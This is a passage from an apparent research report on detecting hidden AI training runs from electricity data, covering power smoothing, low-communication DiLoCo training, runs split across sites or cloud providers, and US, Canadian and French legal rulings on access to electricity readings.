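Smoothing makes the type of work much harder to identify. Without its rapid power swings, a training run drawing a constant 91 megawatts looks like a large cryptocurrency mine or any other set of machines that runs without pause. An inference service may still be recognisable by slower changes in demand. If it drew 100 megawatts for twelve hours and 60 for the other twelve, flattening its demand to the 80-megawatt average would take 20 × 12 = 240 megawatt-hours of storage, far more than is needed to hide a one-second rhythm. A site whose load is flat from second to second but lower at night is more likely to be serving users, although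 some inference work, such as processing large batches of documents, can also run all night.

For now, flat power use may itself be a clue that a data centre is training models. Uptime Institute says that inference doesn't create similar swings, so operators running inference have less reason to smooth their power use. This clue will weaken if smoothing hardware becomes standard. NVIDIA's new power supplies contain capacitors whatever the GPUs are running, and the company also plans to offer them for its GB200 racks. An engineer quoted by Utility Dive notes that they are limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

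Suppose 90% of training sites and 10% of inference sites have flat traces. A flat trace is nine times as likely at a training site as at an inference site. If 80% of inference sites had flat traces, the ratio would fall to about 1.1, and a verifier could infer almost nothing from a flat trace.

Storage barely affects estimates of computing based on metered power, because total energy stays nearly the same. Dummy work makes those estimates less certain. In the example, an operator could attribute 9 megawatts of average demand to smoothing, and a meter couldn't show whether that power went into useless multiplications or real work. Choukse and colleagues mention that a useful low-priority job could serve as the filler, though stopping and restarting it would cause delays. A verifier who accepted smoothing as an explanation for extra energy would need some other way to check what the filler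 was.

The purpose of the computation was never visible in the trace, so smoothing makes no difference to it.

### Metering behind the storage

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that if a data centre has energy storage, a verifier could move the meter to a point between the storage and the machines, or add another there. The load at that point hasn't yet been smoothed, so its rhythm is still present.

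The verifier could also put a meter on the storage itself. To flatten the load, the storage has to charge and discharge at the rate of the training steps, so its own power carries the rhythm. With a second meter at the grid connection, the verifier can work out the original load:

machines' load = power from the grid − power into the storage.

In the example, the grid meter always reads 91 megawatts. While the chips compute, the storage discharges at 9 megawatts, so the machines' load is 91 + 9 = 100 megawatts. While the chips communicate, the storage charges at 21 megawatts, so the load is 91 − 21 = 70 megawatts. A verifier who has both the grid and storage readings, and knows about all the storage on the site, can therefore calculate the machines' load despite the smoothing.

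Both meters can stay well away from the chips if the storage serves the whole site or a row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, and NVIDIA puts its capacitors inside the rack's power supplies. The power on the grid side of those supplies is already smooth, so the verifier would have to measure on the other side, inside the rack. NVIDIA says its racks can tolerate rapid changes in power internally, so the swings should still be measurable there.

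This would take many more meters. The cluster with 83,000 GPUs has 36 in each rack, or about 2,300 racks. The verifier may not need to meter them all, because every rack in a synchronised run has the same rhythm. If a hidden run used a tenth of the racks, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. That assumes the operator can't find out which racks have meters and keep the run off them. The verifier would also need access to the inside of the racks, whereas a facility meter can be outside the building.

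Moving the meter doesn't help with dummy work or power floors, because both act on the GPU itself and so the current is already smoother everywhere along the supply cable. A fast current probe might still distinguish dummy multiplications from training by finer fluctuations in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relied on such differences between stages of work, but they didn't test it with power smoothing switched on.

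### Detectors and smoothed traces

Nobody appears to have published a test of a training detector on recordings from a smoothed cluster. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, in which two of the eight disguises resemble partial smoothing. One makes power change more gradually between high and low, and the other raises power during the communication phase while keeping the average the same. The tracker detected every training window at every strength of both disguises.

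A plausible reason for this is that making the changes gradual removes the higher multiples of the rhythm but leaves the basic rhythm in place. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) likewise describes power smoothing as rounding the transitions between phases. The tracker also compares each frequency with others in the same trace, so shrinking all the fluctuations by the same factor makes no difference until meter noise or other loads exceed what is left. A GPU power floor of 90% would reduce the swing in the 100-megawatt example from 30 megawatts to about 10, which might well remain detectable.

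But these simulations may be too favourable to the verifier. As in the test of mixing a run with other jobs, the tracker may sometimes have found a smaller training job on the same site instead of the main run. Detection also fell sharply when nearly all of the swing near the middle of the band was missing. Kimpson and colleagues accept that storage large enough to flatten the load completely would remove any signature from the readings of a grid-side meter.

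Smoothing is another possible reason why both spectral lines disappeared from the Dominion site's record on 22 July.

A direct test would be to measure power during the same training run with smoothing on and off, both inside the racks and at the grid connection. NVIDIA ran a similar, smaller test on one power shelf in a GB200 rack, comparing its old and new power supplies. The new ones removed most of the variation on the grid side. However, NVIDIA was measuring the benefit to the grid, and a detector might still find a repeating pattern too weak to concern a grid operator.

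## AI training spread across sites that rarely communicate

The power swings that smoothing equipment removes come from thousands of chips working in sync. Low-communication training removes much of that coordination, because groups of machines exchange updates only once in many training steps. The groups can be in different cities, so the whole run may not be measured by any single meter. Developers have ordinary reasons to train this way, since one site may not have enough power for a very large run, and a single broken chip can stop all the others in a tightly linked cluster.

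### Exchanging updates once every 500 steps

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups average their gradients, the corrections each has calculated, and all apply the same result. This keeps the copies identical, but each time every group has to send roughly a model's worth of data and wait for the slowest group.

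Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies drift apart for a while. Their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats four operations:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. Site i ends with weights θᵢ.
3. The k sites average their changes: Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k.
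4. An outer update uses Δ to adjust the shared weights, which then go back to every site.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The average decrease is 0.09, so the simplest outer update sets the weight to 0.91. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

In the main experiment, eight sites each took 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The model had 150 million weights, so one copy takes up 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. A site that sent that much data at every step would send 38,400 gigabytes over the run, compared with about 77 gigabytes for 128 exchanges.

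The model trained with rare exchanges had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computing in the same time. Using the same computing for eight times as many consecutive steps gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. But the largest model in the study had only 400 million weights.

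The original method reduces the total amount of data but still sends it in bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that splits the weights into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. That version still requires the sites to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. Each group of machines trains at its own speed, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups.

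### How large these runs have become

The Google researchers trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight decoupled groups of chips, and the models did about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tests. The method's main benefit was reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could keep running with fewer chips.

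Other developers have trained models over the ordinary internet. The INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a newer model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Its training run spent 94.5% of the time computing and compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives an outdated maximum of 10 billion parameters for models trained across continents. Companies don't have to disclose how they train, so larger runs may exist.

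AI training could be spread across a few very large sites or hundreds of small ones. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it feasible to link 23 large data centres, totalling 10 gigawatts, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Sites that large would be easy to find. Rahman is more concerned with small, unregistered sites, and built a simulator to estimate how much computing they would waste.

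In that model, exchanging updates infrequently wastes 2 to 10% of the computing, and compressing them wastes about 1%. Averaging copies of the AI model that have drifted apart causes most of the loss, wasting between 10 and 85%. Overall efficiency falls from about 80% with two sites to 15% with more than 600. Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the AI model and wastes more computing. Rahman estimates that hardware for a run spread over small sites would cost about $31 million for 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The larger run would produce an AI model only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at one site.

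These losses look too high compared with Google's results. The simulator estimates that a run across seven sites is about 60% efficient, while Google's training across eight groups matched ordinary training. Part of the gap may arise because a moderate loss of computing barely changes scores on standard tests. Rahman also says that the simulator's extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and Google's models were much smaller than those the simulator covers.

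### The rhythm at one site and across many

According to Parshall, nobody had published power measurements of a DiLoCo-style run by November 2026. Any account of such a run's power use is therefore inferred from the algorithm and from power recordings of ordinary training.

Between exchanges, each site does ordinary synchronous training, so its meter should show the same kind of rhythm as a separate run of that size. Kimpson and colleagues say their facility detector does not cover runs that abandon synchronous steps, but a large site in a DiLoCo run still uses them. The table lists what a meter at one site would probably show.

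| Method | When sites exchange updates | Expected pattern at one site's meter |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | Every step | The cadence of the whole run |
| DiLoCo | Once in hundreds of steps | The site's own cadence, with a pause at each exchange |
| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment at a time, during training | The site's own cadence, with little or no pause |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment at a time, without waiting for other groups | The site's own cadence, at its own speed |

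A meter that covers several sites would show smaller swings relative to their combined load if the sites' timing is unrelated, because the square-root rule for independent loads would apply. For example, if 16 sites each draw 10 megawatts and swing by 3 megawatts, their combined load would swing by 48 megawatts, or 30%, when they are in step. With unrelated timing, it would typically swing by √16 × 3 = 12 megawatts, or 7.5%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and Kimpson and colleagues don't apply the rule to training sites.

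The sites in an original DiLoCo run would start each round together, but their training steps would probably soon drift out of alignment. In Ko and Zhu's model of training power, the length of a step varies randomly by about 10%. After n steps, a site's timing is off by about 0.1 × √n steps, which is half a step after 25 steps. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would be out of alignment for nearly all of the round. They would lose alignment even sooner if they used different chips.

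A verifier can avoid the cancellation by metering each site separately, unless the groups share a building. Google developed the decoupled version to keep large clusters running when chips fail, so an operator could adopt it inside one data centre without meaning to hide anything. With eight groups behind one facility meter, the power swing would typically be √8, or about 2.8, times that of one group. A conventional run would produce a swing eight times that of one group, so the decoupled swing would be about a third as large. If the groups' cadences differed, the spectrum would also contain several weak lines instead of one strong one. Nobody has tested a detector on this arrangement.

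Very small sites have a weaker rhythm in their power use, because much of the dip in power during each training step comes from chips waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues measured a training rhythm of only a few watts on a single A100 drawing about 370 watts.

Parshall tested slightly larger sites by adding recordings of training on 16 H100 chips to real recordings from university and laboratory power networks. In one fine-tuning job, the chips' power swung up and down by about 2.4 kilowatts, or 9% of the 26 kilowatts that such a site would draw with its cooling. A detector's ability to find this rhythm depended heavily on the wiring. When all the chips drew from one of the supply's three phases, the detector found the rhythm in every hour at the meter of a building drawing about 250 kilowatts. When the load was spread evenly over the phases, the rhythm stood out clearly in only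 one combination of meter, season and detector setting, and then in only 32% of hours. The start of a job was easier to notice. It showed at the building's meter in at least 98% of trials, however the site was wired, but was lost among other loads on the campus's main supply.

These tests used ordinary training, which each site in a DiLoCo run also does between exchanges, so they are probably the closest evidence available. Parshall says AI wrote both the appendix containing these tests and the one cited earlier.

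The pauses in the original method could provide a second clue. Parshall simulated a small site that stopped for each exchange, and a detector found 89% of the restarts to within two seconds. But other loads on the same line produced 258 similar rises a day, and a site that exchanged updates every 38 minutes, like INTELLECT-1, would add only about 38 of its own each day. Restarts at the same moment in several places would be stronger evidence that the sites belonged to one run. However, even unrelated buildings on one campus changed load together about twice as often as expected by chance. The streaming and decoupled versions might not pause at all.

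### When every site is below the limit

A large run can also be split across sites that are each too small to matter individually, a problem that better meters can't solve. Suppose a rule applies to runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer spreads a run of 2 × 10²⁵ evenly over 20 sites, so that each does 10²⁴. A verifier could identify training at all 20 and still find each one within the limit. To enforce the rule, the verifier has to show that the sites are training the same model, which it can't do from the rhythm of the training steps at each site.

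The verifier may not know where to put the meters if the sites are small. MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman adds that even if a regulator found an unregistered site, it might be unable to prove that the site was part of a larger run.

Parshall suggests random inspections. If a run has S hidden sites, the share of candidate buildings that inspectors must visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

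1 − 0.05^(1/S).

Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 131 sites with 16 chips each, and that about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide such a site. Inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of these places, or about 2,650 a year for two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out around 30,000 inspections a year. If inspectors missed the chips on half their visits to the right buildings, they would need twice as many visits.

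Spreading a run over more sites makes it easier to find at least one. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The number of inspections therefore depends on how many sites a run needs, and estimates of that differ widely. For 10²⁶ operations, Rahman's simulator gives more than 4,700 sites. Parshall's figure of 131 comes from changing how the simulator calculates the loss from averaging and assuming faster connections and sites with as much memory as they need. With 4,700 sites, Parshall's formula would call for only about 75 inspections a year.

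### Runs split among cloud providers

A developer who rents chips could divide a run among several cloud companies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Heim and colleagues think one provider could fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, because it holds the records for all of them. To spot a run split among several providers, the companies would have to pool their records, which raises questions of commercial secrecy and competition law.

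*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies verify their customers' identities, log basic data about each job, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated model.

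Each provider first compares a job with three cut-offs: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The total-operations cut-off is well below the legal limit to catch parts of a run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ for a limit of 10²⁶. The second stage adds up a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the limit, the regulator investigates.

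For example, a customer might run a job of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at each of four providers. Each job is below the limit of 10²⁶, but the four total 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't evade the first stage by disguising their work, because they can add fake activity but can't reduce the computing that training needs. This is reasonable for a test based on size, but a large inference service would exceed the same cut-offs, so the test doesn't identify training. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections this causes because few customers can afford a frontier run.

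A provider that wanted fewer false alarms would need a classifier that separates training from inference, and Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails if customers can fool the classifier, as some disguises fooled theirs. Adding up the parts of a split run also leaves less room for error than detecting a single run. In the example, missing one of the four jobs would leave a total of 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit. If each provider independently recognised training 90% of the time, the chance of recognising all four jobs would be 0.9⁴, or 66%. The chance of recognising at least one would be 99.99%, but a single job would appear legal because it is below the limit.

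The proposal includes no experiments, and some of its premises are becoming outdated. Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would work at a large scale, partly because the examples they knew had at most about a billion parameters. They also expected traffic between sites to remain conspicuous even after a thousandfold reduction. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 gigabytes. With the 146-fold compression that Rahman reports for Covenant-72B, an exchange would be about one gigabyte, which many ordinary cloud customers transfer routinely. Seferis and Fist say the only case their method can't handle is sites that exchange almost no data.

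Providers would also have to share records often. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total computing to the US export-control agency twice a year, and says they would probably need a shared platform to catch customers who use several providers. Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier training run at about 100 days, so one could begin and end between two reports. None of these records would exist for a developer who owned the chips. For that case, Rahman recommends tracking chips from their sale, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Rahman also wants registration to depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because a site with little memory can't hold a large model.

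## Court rulings on inferring activity from electricity data

Anyone who wants to find hidden computers from their electricity use needs legal access to the readings. Courts in the United States and Canada have considered such access mostly in cases about indoor cannabis farms. Much like a verifier, the police wanted to use the readings to infer what was happening inside a building without entering it.

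The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, as does section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Police don't need a warrant to collect electricity data unless doing so counts as a search. Searches usually require a warrant, but courts accept some warrantless ones as reasonable. To decide whether collecting the data is a search, judges in both countries ask whether the customer could reasonably expect the information to stay private.

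### Kyllo and the heat of a house

The most influential US ruling concerned thermal imaging of a home. In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis at his home in Oregon. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the heat readings, tips from informants and Kyllo's utility bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

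In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that agents conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a house. The ruling covers government use of a device that isn't in general public use to learn details of a home that it could previously have learned only by going inside. The majority rejected the argument that the agents had only drawn an inference from heat on the outside of the house. That point matters for electricity data because a meter records only a total, so any conclusion about what people are doing is an inference.

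The Court sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether the agents had enough evidence for a warrant without the heat readings. The Court didn't decide whether the agents could use the utility bills.

### Records the utility already holds

Police often don't need to measure electricity use themselves, because the utility has the readings. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a bank or telephone company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine.

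The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to electricity in *United States v. McIntyre* (2011). Police had obtained a customer's ordinary meter readings from the utility without a warrant, and the customer argued that this was a search under *Kyllo*. The court disagreed because the police got the information from the utility's records instead of pointing a device at the house. Whether police needed a warrant to learn something about a home could therefore depend on how they learned it.

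*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) weakened the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company, with about 100 positions a day. The Supreme Court ruled, again by five to four, that this was a search. It reasoned that people need phones to take part in modern life, so they don't share their location voluntarily in any meaningful sense. But the majority called its decision narrow and left the older cases on bank and telephone records in place.

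Electricity data could fall on either side of that line. People can't easily live without electricity, and a smart meter records its use continuously, much as a phone network records location. A monthly total is closer to an ordinary business record, so *McIntyre* may well still apply to monthly bills even if *Carpenter* protects more detailed readings.

### Fifteen-minute readings in Naperville

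The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the utility that supplies its residents with electricity. An $11 million federal grant helped the city replace residents' old meters with smart ones that record electricity use every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month instead of once. The utility kept the readings for up to three years. Residents couldn't refuse a smart meter, but they could have its wireless transmitter switched off.

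A residents' group sued the city of Naperville, Illinois, arguing that smart-meter readings revealed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, ruled that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one.

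The judges thought the readings were at least as revealing as the thermal imaging in *Kyllo*. Police could use the readings to infer, more confidently than with a thermal imager, that someone was running grow lights, and could check many homes over many years. The third-party doctrine didn't apply because the city itself was collecting the data. Even if the utility had been a separate party, the court doubted that residents had accepted constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity. It distinguished *McIntyre* because that case was about police obtaining traditional readings later, not about the utility collecting them.

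The court found the search reasonable mainly because the utility wasn't looking for crimes. Its own staff handled the data, nobody entered the homes, and the city had promised not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The meters also had public benefits, such as faster repairs after power cuts and prices that vary with the time of day. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them.

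The ruling is weak evidence of what such meters can reveal. The lower court had stopped the case before trial, so the appeal judges had to assume the group's factual claims were true. Ombiro's programs recognised appliances poorly in unfamiliar homes even with a reading about every eight seconds, so a trial might have shown that 15-minute readings reveal less about appliances than the group claimed. It is probably easier to infer whether anyone is at home.

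It is also unclear how long the ruling will protect customers. Kerr (2018), in the legal commentary *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, describes the recording as a search at least until such meters come into general public use. The Seventh Circuit took that phrase to mean that the general public routinely uses the technology, and said that only part of a specialised industry had adopted smart meters. Smart meters are now common, but a utility installing them on every house may not count as the public using them.

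### Sacramento's lists of heavy users

At the request of police, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility in California, searched its records for signs of cannabis growing for more than a decade, something Naperville had promised not to do. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, challenged the practice in court. According to them, SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year for high monthly use, examined hourly readings for suspicious patterns, and gave police more than 33,000 tips.

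Some of the tips were wrong. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, plaintiff Alfonso Nguyen describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the second, the deputies accused him of growing cannabis, saying that SMUD had reported high electricity use. Nguyen says nobody in the home has ever grown it. EFF doesn't report how many of the 33,000 tips led to cannabis, so the tips can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

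The plaintiffs also alleged discrimination. Sacramento fined property owners nearly $100 million over two years for growing cannabis, and EFF says more than 85% of the fines were against owners of Asian descent.

California law requires publicly owned utilities to keep customers' usage data confidential. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) relied on an exception for an "ongoing investigation" to share data with police. Police requested the data on a form that SMUD had drafted, which already had the claim of an ongoing investigation printed on it. On 20 November 2025, the county court ruled that regular requests for whole zip codes, without evidence that anyone had committed a crime, were not an investigation. It also rejected SMUD's arguments that it owned the data and that customers had consented to the searches.

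The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (8 January 2026) orders the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) to stop giving police customer information by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation. The finding covers only requests that were made on the pre-printed form and asked for whole zip codes on a regular cycle. SMUD can still disclose a particular customer's data in a genuine investigation.

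The plaintiffs lost their other claims, including the argument that the practice was an unreasonable search under California's constitution, and the court ruled for the city and its police chief on every claim. EFF objects that the constitutional ruling misses the main problem, which is that SMUD searched detailed readings on behalf of the police and passed on what it found. This objection would also matter for AI. If a government asked a utility to run a training detector and report only the addresses it flagged, the government would get the inference without ever receiving the readings.

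SMUD appears to have accepted the result. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), filed in March, quotes the utility as saying it "will happily comply" and mentions no appeal. California's ordinary deadline for an appeal, at most 180 days after judgment, passed in July. EFF says public utilities throughout California should take note, but a county court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

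Parshall's proposal to look for large, flat loads would also search every customer's readings without a particular suspect. A publicly owned utility in California that did this for the police would probably face the same objection. A legislature could remove that objection by expressly allowing such searches, but the constitutional question would remain.

### How Canadian judges divided

Canada's Supreme Court first considered the issue in *R. v. Plant (R.S.)* (1993). After an anonymous tip about cannabis, police in Calgary looked up a house in the utility's computer records and found that it used about four times as much electricity as similar homes. The majority ruled that the police didn't need a warrant, because electricity totals don't reveal the "biographical core" of personal information, meaning intimate details of someone's lifestyle and choices. Justice Beverley McLachlin disagreed,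 arguing that the records could reveal a good deal about what went on in a home.

A later case involved much more detailed readings. Police suspected Daniel Gomboc of growing cannabis because of signs such as condensation on the windows, water-stained curtains and a roof free of snow. Without a warrant, they asked the utility, Enmax, to install a digital recording ammeter on the supply line to record power use over time, according to *Supreme Court of Canada Considers Privacy of Utility Customer Data*, a summary by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. The readings fitted the lighting cycle of a cannabis farm, and police used them with the other evidence to get a search warrant.

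The trial court convicted Gomboc. Alberta's appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court restored the conviction by seven votes to two. The seven judges gave different reasons, according to the summary published with the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010).

| Opinion | Judges | Could Gomboc expect the pattern to stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| Deschamps | 4 | No, because it revealed no intimate details, and a regulation allowed Enmax to give it to the police |
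| Abella | 3 | No, because the regulation made any such expectation unreasonable |
| McLachlin and Fish (dissenting) | 2 | Yes, and the regulation didn't change that |

The regulation let customers ask Enmax to keep their information confidential. Gomboc hadn't asked, but the dissenters didn't think this should count against him. They called the case "a police operation that co-opted an electric utility", as TheCourt.ca's *Gomboc, Continued* reports. Enmax had installed the recorder because the police asked for it, whereas the police in *Plant* looked at records the utility kept for its own purposes.

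Krcmar (2011), a newspaper columnist, counted five of the nine judges as accepting that Canadians have a privacy right in their electricity readings, namely the two dissenters, Abella, and the two judges who joined her. That count may be too high, because the published summary describes Abella as ruling only on what would follow if such a right existed. Only four judges held that a detailed pattern of power use reveals nothing private. The other three judges in the majority, including Abella, relied on the regulation, so the result could differ where no such regulation exists.

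In *R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), an Ontario utility noticed a pattern of electricity use that suggested cannabis growing and told the police. The province's appeal court ruled that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data that supports inferences about what is happening in a home, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Ontario Court of Appeal Recognizes Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*. The court found that police had violated the customers' rights by taking the data, but it still allowed the evidence and dismissed the appeal.

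### Consent for half-hourly readings in France

European data-protection law usually regulates smart meters through customer consent. In France, meters send daily totals to the network operator by default, but an energy supplier needs the customer's consent to collect hourly or half-hourly readings.

In February 2020 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, announced formal notices to two large suppliers, EDF and Engie. Each had used a single tick box to get consent for both daily and half-hourly readings, so customers couldn't agree to one and refuse the other. CNIL decided that this consent was not specific or informed enough, and that the companies were keeping some data too long. It gave them three months to fix the problems.

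CNIL thus treated the reading interval as important in itself, as the Seventh Circuit had. But the EU's data-protection regulation protects people, not companies, so a data-centre company couldn't use it to keep its own electricity readings private.

### Whether an inference is enough for a warrant

Electricity data that police obtain lawfully may still be too weak as evidence to justify entering a building. US police need probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The Court has declined to express it as a percentage.

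In *Kyllo*, *Plant* and *Gomboc*, the police combined electricity data with other evidence, so none of these rulings shows how strong an electricity pattern is as evidence on its own. A new trial in *Gomboc* might have shown this indirectly. Alberta's appeal court had wanted one to decide whether the condensation and other signs were enough without the recorder's data, but the Supreme Court's ruling made it unnecessary.

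The earlier example of 1,000 sites helps show why other evidence matters. Only about a quarter of the flagged sites were guilty, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose investigators then find a second, independent clue at one of them, such as an unexplained purchase of GPUs, that is five times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one. The odds of guilt become 5 to 3, a probability of about 63%. A judge might well grant a warrant based on both clues but not on the first alone.

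*Florida v. Harris* (2013) may be the best guide to how a US court would treat a classifier. The Supreme Court ruled that a drug dog's good results in controlled tests can be enough for police to trust its alert, though the defendant can challenge the tests. A government could similarly present a training detector's detection and false-alarm rates. The operator would have a strong objection to the detectors published so far, which researchers have tested on simulated sites or single GPUs but not on the power readings of a large inference service.

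### Business premises

Most of the reasoning in these cases depends on the special status of the home. Businesses also have some protection from searches, but they usually want to protect trade secrets, such as a model's design, rather than details of private life, such as when people sleep.

In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the US environmental agency did not conduct a search when it photographed a 2,000-acre chemical plant from an aircraft with a precise mapping camera, without a warrant. The Court distinguished that case in *Kyllo* because an industrial site lacks the special protection of a home. But it had warned in *Dow* that the government might need a warrant to watch a business with highly sophisticated equipment that the public can't generally get, such as satellite technology. A company could argue that a meter able to detect training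 is such equipment.

Inspectors who want to enter a building need more authority. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho refused to admit an OSHA safety inspector. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant. To get one, the agency didn't have to show that the firm had probably broken the law, only that it had chosen the firm under a general, neutral plan. Parshall's random inspections of buildings that use a lot of electricity might satisfy this test if Congress authorised them. A plan that included private homes would be harder to justify.

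The Supreme Court allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and junkyards. It has kept that group small, and AI data centres aren't in it.

### Compulsory reporting by miners and data centres

A government can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring companies to report their own electricity use. In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried this with cryptocurrency miners, which it estimated used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. It ordered commercial miners to answer a survey about their use.

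Federal agencies normally have to invite public comments before starting such a survey, but the EIA had used an emergency procedure to skip that step. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in Texas in February. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the miners would probably succeed in showing there was no emergency. The EIA then settled, agreeing to end the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received, and ask for public comments on any new version.

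The dispute was therefore about procedure. The judge didn't rule that miners have a right to keep their electricity use secret, so an agency that followed the normal steps might be able to require the same information.

The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report figures such as energy and water use every year. The 2026 reports are due by 15 May. The EU publishes only combined figures. An annual total could help a regulator list large sites, but it could not show what their computers are doing.

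The 500-kilowatt limit would also miss smaller clusters. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt, so the limit corresponds to roughly 500 H100s, about 30 times the 16 at which MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration. A developer who spread a run over many small sites, as in Parshall's example, wouldn't have to report any of them.

In its May 2026 alert, NERC recommended questions about the work each site does. In the United States, a verifier would learn far more from the answers than from an energy total, but the answers depend on what the site's owner chooses to declare.

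### A fast meter outside a data centre

None of the judgments above concerned a computing facility, and none involved readings frequent enough to detect training steps. If a US agency installed a meter outside a data centre and recorded power twice a second, the minimum rate in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it would take readings 1,800 times as often as Naperville's meters did.

The agency would lose most of the arguments that helped Naperville, because it would be collecting the data to enforce a rule and would need the frequent readings the Seventh Circuit warned about. But the building wouldn't be a home, and a court might see the meter as no more intrusive than the aerial camera in *Dow*. A current probe inside a server would be harder to defend, because someone would have to enter the building to install it.

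The agency might instead ask a utility for recordings it already makes to protect the grid. A data-centre company would then have to persuade a court that *Carpenter* covers a company's electricity use as well as a person's movements. A similar question would arise if a cloud provider handed over its customers' power readings. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it wouldn't stop the provider from examining the readings itself, though contracts or other laws might.

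Consent would remove much of the uncertainty. The Seventh Circuit told Naperville that it could have avoided the lawsuit by giving residents a real choice about the meters. Data-centre companies could agree to metering in a contract, or as a condition of a licence or a government subsidy. But a company that couldn't realistically refuse might argue, as Naperville's residents did, that it hadn't really consented.
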